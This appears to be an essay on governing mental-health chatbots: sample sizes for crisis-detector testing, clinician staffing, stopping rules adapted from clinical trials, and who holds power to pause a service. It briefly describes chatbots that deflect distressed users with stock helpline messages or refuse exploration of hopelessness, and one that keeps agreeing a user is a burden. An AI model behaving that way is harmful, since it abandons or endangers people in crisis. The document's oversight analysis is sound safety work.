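In December 2025 a US ethics board granted the Sona study exempt status under a rule for benign behavioural interventions. Glasner and colleagues describe Sona as a "benign wellness tool", yet they expected about 40 suicide-risk escalations in each phase and received at least twice as many. The exemption also came seven months before the second phase, which added a conversation detector.

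A study of a wellness app can qualify for light review, so the board may have decided correctly. But its decision doesn't show that the detector or the handover worked. Someone with clinical expertise has to judge that separately. A safety officer can't replace the ethics committee, because experimenting on people without their agreement is unacceptable even if the product is safe.

### How many crises a test needs

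Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of crises. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent crises is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the operator therefore needs about 300 crisis conversations without a miss. It needs more if the detector misses any:

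| Missed crises | Crises needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Participants at 13% prevalence | User-weeks at 0.15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 2,300 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 3,650 | 317,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 4,850 | 420,000 |

The operator has to choose how many crises to test before testing starts. If it keeps adding cases after each miss until the result looks good, a poor detector has more chances to pass by luck. A good detector can also fail, since one with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 crises without a miss only 22% of the time.

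The figure of 2,300 participants is probably too low. The 13% comes from Sona's questionnaire, and people who report suicidal thoughts there may never mention them to the chatbot. In Sona's second phase, 650 people produced 50 conversation alerts in 30 days. At that rate, getting 300 alerts in 30 days would take 3,900 people, and some of those alerts would be false. Ten conversations with the same student also provide less evidence than ten with different students, because the detector's errors on one student are probably related.

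Someone also has to find the crises that the detector missed. Staff can read every conversation in a pilot with 50 students, but not across 200,000 user-weeks. Reading only a sample of the unflagged conversations adds uncertainty, which makes the required numbers even larger.

Small pilots therefore can't show that missed crises are rare. If 13% of the 400 students on the waiting list had a crisis conversation, there would be 52. Catching all of them would show only that the miss rate was below about 6%. A pilot with 50 students might have six crises, and even with no misses the true rate could be 39%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 50%, because it overstates the limit in very small samples.)

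A small pilot is still worth running, because it can show whether alerts arrive, whether staff reach people and whether users understand what they agreed to. Evidence about the miss rate must come mainly from the silent run or from several services that pool their data. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop suggested a trusted third party that could hold sensitive conversations for researchers. Without one, the university could begin with a miss-rate limit of 5%, which requires 60 crises without a miss to demonstrate, and keep staff reading the conversations until it has enough cases to test a stricter limit.

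The largest companies have plenty of cases. With a billion weekly users, ChatGPT would produce 200,000 user-weeks in one week from 0.02% of them. OpenAI could therefore try a new detector on a small share of its users before releasing it to everyone. The main cost would be paying clinicians to review the conversations.

### Staffing and the handover

An operator should open the chat only when someone can respond to an alert. Sona applied this rule to its questionnaire but left its chat open at weekends when no clinicians were on duty. Keeping one person available at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 full-time staff before holidays and sickness. One person may also be too few, since in Sona's protocol for acute cases one clinician keeps the user on the phone while a colleague contacts the user's emergency contact or local services.

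If the university can afford staff cover only on weekdays, it could close open-ended chat at night and offer fixed exercises and a staffed helpline number instead. Students would lose the night-time conversation that makes chatbots attractive, but the university would not be inviting disclosures that nobody will read until Monday.

Before launch, staff should pose as users and trigger alerts without warning, including during shift changes. They should measure how many people end up talking to someone, because even an alert that arrives on time may not result in a conversation. *Suicide risk and REDCap* reports a clinical trial in which staff made up to three attempts to contact participants whose answers suggested a risk. They reached the participant in 69.1% of 55 cases, but on the first attempt in only 32.7%. That is better than Sona's clinicians did, but an operator should still plan for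 several attempts and for many people who never answer.

The chatbot should also stay in the conversation during the handover. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* points out that users may feel rejected if they are redirected abruptly, and recommends keeping some continuity while moving them towards human care. The university could test this by having the chatbot explain who will call and keep talking until that person is on the line.

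### Local resources, languages and subgroups

A crisis number is useful only if it works where the user is. Sona's researchers prepared a list of crisis and mental health resources for each US state before they began. An operator should have someone phone every service on its list, check the opening hours and languages, and repeat these checks regularly. Before the pilot starts, it should also tell the services, including local crisis teams, about the chatbot and ask whether they can take more referrals.

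Good average results can hide poor ones for a smaller group. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* reports that no large-scale deployment of AI mental health tools has been systematically evaluated for equity. The sample-size problem is worse for smaller groups because the 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately. If 30 of the 300 crises involved Spanish speakers and the detector missed none, its miss rate in Spanish could still be almost 10%. The operator could collect more Spanish cases, have staff read every Spanish conversation, or launch only in English and tell people so.

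### Versions, incidents and closure

Test results apply only to the version tested. The university should record the model, its instructions, the detector's threshold and the list of resources, and keep them all fixed during the pilot. If it has to change one, it should repeat the offline test first. The contract with the supplier should require notice of any change to the model. If the supplier won't agree, the university can't know how long its evidence will stay valid, which is a good reason to choose another supplier.

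Someone who does not report to the product team should review incidents. Stade and colleagues recommend collecting adverse events systematically, including cases where the model behaves unexpectedly or fails to detect someone at high risk. The reviewer needs access to transcripts, system logs and staff records, because a missed crisis might be caused by a fault in the detector, a problem with the phone system or a nurse's excessive workload. Near misses should be recorded with other incidents. For example, if a clinician happens to notice a crisis that the software missed, that should be recorded as a detector failure even if the person is unharmed.

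The university also needs a plan for closing the service before the pilot starts. The plan should cover how much notice students will get, what will happen to their conversations and who will follow up open cases. The university should reserve money for this work in advance, because the service might close for lack of funds. It also needs to tell students at sign-up that the chatbot is a pilot and when it is due to end, so that they don't come to rely on it as permanent support.

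### Do these demands keep help from people who have none?

Meeting all these requirements takes time, and people in distress may have no other help in the meantime. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure that half of US adults who need mental health services never receive any treatment. A small charity might never afford round-the-clock staff, even if its chatbot would be better than nothing. Strict requirements could also mean that only companies large enough to meet them offer chatbots, along with companies that avoid them by not calling their product a mental health service.

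Kaveladze and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft, argue that developers already deny people support by designing chatbots to avoid liability. A teenager who opens up for the first time and gets only a standard helpline message may not try again. The researchers would prefer chatbots to act like community helpers, the teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to notice a crisis, stay supportive and help the person find care. Their argument is a good reason not to test only for caution. At the offline stage, the university should fail a chatbot that abandons a user in crisis, even if it gives the right telephone number.

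It is a weaker argument against the gates themselves. Kaveladze and colleagues also want independent audits, and they propose legal protection for developers who can show they follow agreed guidelines. This protection could make careful testing worthwhile for a small operator if the guidelines required evidence from real use and not just paperwork.

Staged access partly addresses the objection, because some people get help before the operator has all its evidence. The university could open the chatbot to 50 students within weeks if its staff read every conversation, and add more students as results came in. It could offer low-risk features, such as sleep exercises, to the whole waiting list from the start. It could also give the first places to students with no other support, although they may be at higher risk and will need more staff time.

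The remaining students still have to wait, and many will turn to a general-purpose chatbot. If the university's chatbot is much safer than that one, the delay harms these students, but the university can't know whether it is safer without testing. The university should therefore move quickly through the stages that use only staff time and recorded conversations, and spend longer on the stages where a failure could hurt someone.

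## When to pause, restrict or continue a deployment

A university that opens its chatbot to 50 students will eventually get bad news, such as a missed crisis, a sick clinician or an email from the supplier about a new model. It then has more options than carrying on or shutting down:

| Action | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop enrolling new users | The cause of a problem is still unclear | People on the waiting list wait longer |
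| Exclude a group | The harm is concentrated in one group, such as speakers of one language | That group loses the service, and may have little other help |
| Return to an earlier model | The problem began after an update | Users lose any improvements and may notice a change of manner |
| Require human review | Replies or alerts are unreliable, but staff can check them | Slower replies, more staff time and less privacy |
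| Suspend the chat for everyone | The fault could hurt any user, and nothing milder contains it | Current users suddenly lose support |
| Close with a handover | The operator can't fix the fault, or the service does more harm than good | Users lose the chatbot for good |

Stopping enrolment is usually the least disruptive first step, because current users, who may grieve if they lose the chatbot, can keep using it. Medical researchers also use this step. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* describes a pancreatic cancer trial designed to suspend enrolment if the probability that more than 40% of patients would have serious complications reached 70%. But stopping enrolment doesn't protect people already using the service, so a fault that could hurt them needs a stronger response.

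An operator needs to prepare before it can return to an earlier model or restrict who uses the chatbot. It can't restore a model that the supplier has deleted, or exclude a group it has no way to identify.

### Ending a conversation and pausing the service

Ending a conversation affects one user, who may be in crisis, while pausing the service affects every user, most of whom are not. A user's mention of suicide is therefore never a reason to pause the service. When a conversation reveals a fault in the service, cutting off that user is not always justified.

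The main argument for continuing a chat with someone in crisis is that they may have told nobody else and may not ring a helpline. Szoke and colleagues warn that standard safety filters can stop someone with depression from exploring their hopelessness, because the model simply directs them to mental health resources. Ending the chat also loses the operator its best chance to find out whether the person is safe.

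The argument for stopping is that once a chatbot has misjudged someone, it can do more damage with every reply. It can't visit or examine the person, and a sympathetic conversation at night may replace a call to someone who could. No published trial appears to have compared continuing with stopping, so operators have to rely on clinical judgement.

Deciding whether to pause, restrict or continue is easier if the operator treats generating replies and staying in contact with the user as separate functions. By default, the chatbot should stay in the conversation but drop the original task, ask directly about safety and offer to connect the user with a person. If its replies are dangerous, for example because it keeps agreeing that the user is a burden, the software should stop generating them. It can then switch to clinician-approved text and keep the chat open until a person takes over. Users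 may find fixed text cold, however, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team counted heavy reliance on formulaic replies among the weaknesses of all five models it tested.

A single bad conversation can be a reason to pause the service, because every user talks to the same model. Staff should replay the conversation several times on a test copy. If the dangerous reply keeps recurring, other users are at risk too.

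### How clinical trials decide

In 1967 an outside group advising the US National Institutes of Health recommended that a formal committee review trial results as they came in, because people close to a trial can't be fully objective about it. These committees, now called data monitoring committees or safety monitoring boards, usually consist of clinicians and at least one statistician. They see the results for each treatment group while the trial is running, which the company and the researchers normally don't. They then recommend whether the trial should continue, change or stop.

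Most public chatbots are not part of any clinical trial, but their operators can borrow methods from trials. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) strongly recommends a committee when participants are at risk of death or serious illness. It also lists steps short of stopping, such as changing who can join, lowering the dose, or telling participants about a new risk and asking for their consent again. This guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and the 2006 version stands until the FDA finalises it. ICH, a council of regulators and drug companies, sets the international standard for running trials, which lets the organisation responsible for a trial decide whether to have a committee. The main part of that standard took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to the EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

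One method is to review serious events individually. Under the ICH standard, researchers report each serious adverse event to the sponsor immediately, with a judgement about its cause. According to the FDA, some events are so unusual that a single case can implicate a drug. Others, such as heart attacks in older people, would happen anyway, so researchers have to compare rates between groups. Suicidal crises among distressed people are more like the second kind. However, reviewers can read exactly what the chatbot said beforehand, evidence that a drug trial doesn't have.

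Another method is to set a boundary in advance, so that nobody can explain away bad results after seeing them. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* recommends this even for trials without a comparison group, and most chatbot pilots have none. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial in multiple sclerosis, tolerates serious adverse events in up to 4% of patients. Its boundary is the number of events at which the true rate is at least 90% likely to be above 4%. That number is two among the first 13 to 27 patients and rises to seven among 99 to 117. If the trial reaches the boundary, the researchers must consider whether to continue, but the trial doesn't stop automatically.

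Committees review the data repeatedly, and each review is another chance to mistake random variation for harm. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two standard corrections. Pocock's method uses the same raised threshold at every review, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires very strong evidence early on and less later. For a chatbot, Pocock's is probably the better choice, because an operator needs to be able to stop a badly faulty detector early.

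The FDA says that stopping a trial for harm usually takes less proof than stopping it for benefit. Not every trial follows this closely. *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way* describes a trial of rehabilitation for Aboriginal Australians with brain injuries, in which the committee could recommend stopping if serious events exceeded those in the control condition by three standard errors. Such a strict boundary rarely gives false alarms, but it may expose participants to a real harm for longer.

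### A stopping rule for missed crises

Suppose an operator will tolerate a detector that misses 1% of crises. Even a detector that meets this limit will sometimes miss several through bad luck. If the crises are independent, the chance of exactly *k* misses in 100 confirmed crises is

P(*k*) = [100! ÷ (*k*! × (100 − *k*)!)] × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

The probability of no misses is 36.6%, of one miss 37.0%, of two 18.5% and of three 6.1%. These add up to 98.2%, so the probability of four or more is about 2%. Four misses are therefore hard to explain by chance, and the operator pauses the deployment at the fourth.

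If the rule is to pause a deployment when its detector misses at least four of 100 crises, the deployment should pause as soon as the fourth miss occurs, even if that is only the thirtieth crisis. Pausing then doesn't add false alarms, because any detector with four misses after 30 crises will have at least four after 100.

The operator also needs to know how often the rule would detect a bad detector. *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal*, the protocol for a study of patients stopping a drug for a rare blood disease, includes such a calculation. Its rule for harm had a 10% chance of stopping the study if the true rate of serious events was 6%, and a 93% chance if it was 24%. The same calculation for the chatbot, with a stricter alternative, gives:

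| True miss rate | Chance of a fourth miss within 100 crises | Chance of a third miss within 100 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 2% | 14% | 32% |
| 3% | 35% | 58% |
| 5% | 74% | 88% |
| 10% | 99% | more than 99% |

If the operator pauses the chat at the fourth missed crisis, a detector that misses three times as many crises as the operator tolerates would still get through 100 crises without a pause about two-thirds of the time, so going without a pause is only weak evidence that the detector is good enough. Acting on the third miss would catch more bad detectors but also interrupt more good ones. The operator could use both thresholds, stopping enrolment at the third miss and suspending the chat at the fourth.

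Small pilots need their own thresholds for pausing. If the university tolerates a miss rate of 5% and expects six crises, a system with exactly that miss rate would miss two or more of them only about 3% of the time, so the university could pause the pilot at the second miss.

The rule only works while staff keep reading conversations without alerts. An operator that stops reading them will never count to four.

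### Why repeated checks need a stricter boundary

Suppose the service has 100 confirmed crises every month and the operator restarts the count of misses each month. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 2% chance of triggering a pause in any one month, but a 20% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Raising the threshold to five misses lowers the yearly chance to 4%, but it also slows the response when the detector is worse. If the true miss rate is 5%, the higher threshold lowers the chance of a pause in the first month from 74% to 56%. The chance of a pause within three months is then 92%.

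Adding early checks also raises the chance of pausing a chatbot whose crisis detector is good. Suppose an operator pauses after two misses in the first 20 crises, three in the first 50 or four in the first 100. With a good detector, each of these results has a less than 2% chance of occurring, but the chance that at least one occurs is 3.6%. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* recommends simulating the whole trial and adjusting the cut-off until the rule seldom stops a safe treatment and usually stops an unsafe one. An operator could simulate and adjust its pause rule the same way in an afternoon.

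### Why one death is enough for a review

A threshold based on counts does not work for deaths, because they are too rare and each one matters too much. A service with 10,000 users would average 0.9 suicides a year at the worldwide rate of about nine per 100,000, even if the chatbot had no effect. Four or more would occur in a year by chance about 1% of the time, so a rule like the one for missed crises would not trigger until the fourth death. If the chatbot doubled the risk, the chance of reaching four within a year would still be only 11%, so the rule would probably not detect the harm, and four people would already have died if it did.

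A single death or serious suicide attempt should trigger a review. Within a day, a reviewer independent of the product team should read the person's conversations and check whether the detector raised an alert, whether staff received it and what they did. The university should stop enrolling students until it has those answers. If the chatbot encouraged the person or an alert got lost, the university should suspend the chat at once, since other users face the same danger. Under the ICH standard, sponsors should likewise act promptly on an immediate hazard and then find its cause. If the reviewer finds no fault, the service can continue, and the reviewer should record why.

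The largest companies can't pause a chatbot after every user's suicide, because among a billion users there would be about 250 suicides a day at the worldwide rate. They could still review every death that families or clinicians report to them, and pause or withdraw a model when the same fault appears in several cases.

### Triggers that do not wait for someone to be hurt

Most safety failures begin as ordinary faults that an operator can notice before they cause a missed crisis. The ICH standard asks sponsors to set acceptable ranges in advance for the things that matter most, and to look for a wider problem when a measurement falls outside them. For a chatbot, these triggers could be:

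| Trigger | How the operator notices | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts do not arrive | Staff send test alerts at random hours | Suspend open-ended chat until a test alert gets through |
| No reviewer is available | The rota has a gap, or alerts wait longer than the agreed limit | Offer only fixed exercises and a staffed helpline number |
| The underlying model has changed | The supplier gives notice, or daily test prompts get different replies | Return to the earlier model, or suspend the chat if that is impossible, and repeat the offline tests |
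| Alerts rise or fall without explanation | The weekly count leaves its usual range | Read samples of conversations with and without alerts |
| A group the tests did not cover starts using the service | Users write in a new language or mention being under age | Exclude the group, or have staff read all its conversations |

A change of model is a reason to reconsider a deployment, even when the supplier calls it an improvement. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team concluded that the developers' safety work mattered more than a model's size or whether it was open. A newer, larger model could therefore respond worse to a user in crisis.

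Weekly alert counts vary by chance, so they should be compared with an expected range. A service that averages 40 alerts a week will usually have between 27 and 53. About one week in 20 will fall outside that range even when nothing is wrong, so an unusual count should prompt a check rather than a pause. The check may find that exam season or false alarms raised the count, or that a broken detector lowered it. A normal count does not prove that the detector works, because most of the alerts may be false, so the daily test prompts should include crises that the detector ought to flag.

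The Sona pilot shows how an operator can check that clinicians follow up on alerts. Its software kept prompting clinicians until they had recorded the outcome of each alert, and Glasner and colleagues report complete records for all 365. But some alerts came at weekends, when no clinicians were on duty, so a complete record doesn't show that anyone responded in time. The operator also needs to limit how long an alert can wait for a response.

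### Flagged users whom nobody can reach

In the Sona pilot, more than half of the people with an alert were never reached by a clinician, yet many of them kept using the chatbot. In the second phase, 41 of the 99 unreached participants were still active at least a week after their first alert. Of the 77 whom the researchers could follow for 30 days, 19 were still active at the end.

Blocking these people until they answer the phone would put pressure on them to respond, but it could also remove the only support they have accepted and teach them to hide suicidal thoughts. Letting them carry on as if nothing had happened would make the alert pointless. A better approach is to let them continue on special terms:

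- A clinician reads each new conversation the same day.
- The chatbot says that someone has been trying to get in touch, and asks whether a text message or a call at another time would be easier.
- It asks directly about safety at the start of the next conversation, in words that clinicians have approved.
- A second alert goes to a senior clinician, who decides whether there is enough evidence of immediate danger to contact someone else.

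Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving calls from clinicians for more serious disclosures, since some people may have been avoiding the call rather than missing it. They think that if a user is already in treatment, contacting the user's therapist may be better than contacting emergency services, where that is appropriate and safe. The user should have agreed to this beforehand.

The special terms work only if staff have time to read the conversations. If more unreached users are chatting than staff can review in a day, the operator should stop enrolling people until staff catch up. The operator should also decide in advance how long the terms last, because a user who has had no further alerts for months has a reasonable claim to privacy.

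### Harm with the service and harm without it

The decision to keep a service should depend on whether its users come to more harm with it than they would without it. Faults and misses show that something is wrong, but they don't answer that question. Defenders say that users would otherwise have no help, or would turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Glasner and colleagues argue that reaching even some of the people at risk may be a meaningful improvement on consumer chatbots, which typically have no clinicians to call anyone. Critics say that users might otherwise have told a friend or a therapist. The Sona pilot had no comparison group, so it can't settle this, but it suggests that both sides are right about some users, since most of the people clinicians reached were already in treatment and others were not.

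The answer may therefore differ between groups. Suppose that 400 of a service's 1,000 users have no other help and 600 do, and that the service changes their yearly rates of serious self-harm as follows:

| | No other help (400 people) | Other help (600 people) | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the service | 2.0%, or 8 cases | 1.0%, or 6 cases | 14 |
| With the service for everyone | 1.5%, or 6 cases | 1.2%, or 7.2 cases | 13.2 |
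| With the service only for people with no other help | 1.5%, or 6 cases | 1.0%, or 6 cases | 12 |

If a service prevents harm overall but hurts people who had other support, restricting it is better than continuing it unchanged or closing it. Judging the service only by its overall effect would also overlook an ethical problem, because preventing harm to one person does not entitle an operator to harm another.

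Nobody knows these rates at the start. The university could estimate them by admitting students in random order, since it can't take everyone at once. It would ask all of them, including those still waiting, the same questions about distress, self-harm and contact with other care, and respond to anyone in danger. Several universities could also start in random order, as in the Australian rehabilitation trial, where each site provided its usual care before switching to the new programme. Such studies could detect changes in distress or use of care but would be far too small to detect a change in deaths.

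Closing a chatbot may harm people who have come to rely on it, even if the service should never have opened, because losing a companion after a year is different from never having had one. If the fault isn't putting current users in immediate danger, the operator could stop enrolment immediately and withdraw the chatbot gradually.

An operator can use the wait for a good comparison as an excuse not to act. If it demands proof of harm before acting, its users remain exposed to any harm the chatbot causes in the meantime. The operator should pause the deployment when it reasonably suspects harm, then use the comparison to decide whether to resume.

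### Who should have the power to stop

In clinical trials, the monitoring committee only gives advice, and the sponsor makes the final decision. But under the ICH standard, an ethics committee can also suspend its approval, and researchers may depart from the agreed plan if they need to remove an immediate hazard. If a trial stops early, the researchers must tell participants promptly and make sure those participants get suitable care.

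A company that runs a public chatbot usually has no ethics committee that can overrule it, and it loses users and revenue if it pauses the chatbot. An advisory board that the company can ignore is therefore a weak safeguard. Szoke and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a software system can't monitor its own safety. The same reasoning applies to a product team that decides whether its own launch has failed.

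Pausing a deployment should be easier than restarting it. The clinician on duty should be able to suspend the chat immediately, without asking a manager or being punished for a false alarm. The operator should test the off switch before launch. Where a supplier runs the software, the contract should let the deployer turn it off, since NEDA and its contractor disagreed about who had approved the change to its chatbot, Tessa. A panel whose members have no financial stake in the company should have to approve any restart. It should include a clinician, a statistician and someone who has used such services in a crisis.

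The FDA warns that defining independence too strictly can exclude the people who know most about the subject from the panel. It also advises against appointing members with strong views for or against the product. Product staff can explain the system to the panel and leave before it discusses the results.

A panel that meets every three months would be too slow for a service that can produce hundreds of alerts in 30 days. For short trials, the FDA suggests an independent monitor can do the work faster than a committee. The university could appoint one clinician from another institution to read incident reports each week and call the panel together when needed.

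A fixed rule may not suit every situation. For trials that seem unlikely to show a benefit, the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), also a draft, generally recommends treating the stopping rules as guidelines, because other evidence may matter too. When the concern is safety, an operator can make the pause compulsory and leave the next step to judgement. The chat stops at the fourth missed crisis, whatever the reasons. The panel then decides whether to reopen, restrict or close it, and publishes its reasons, noting any occasion when the company refuses its advice.
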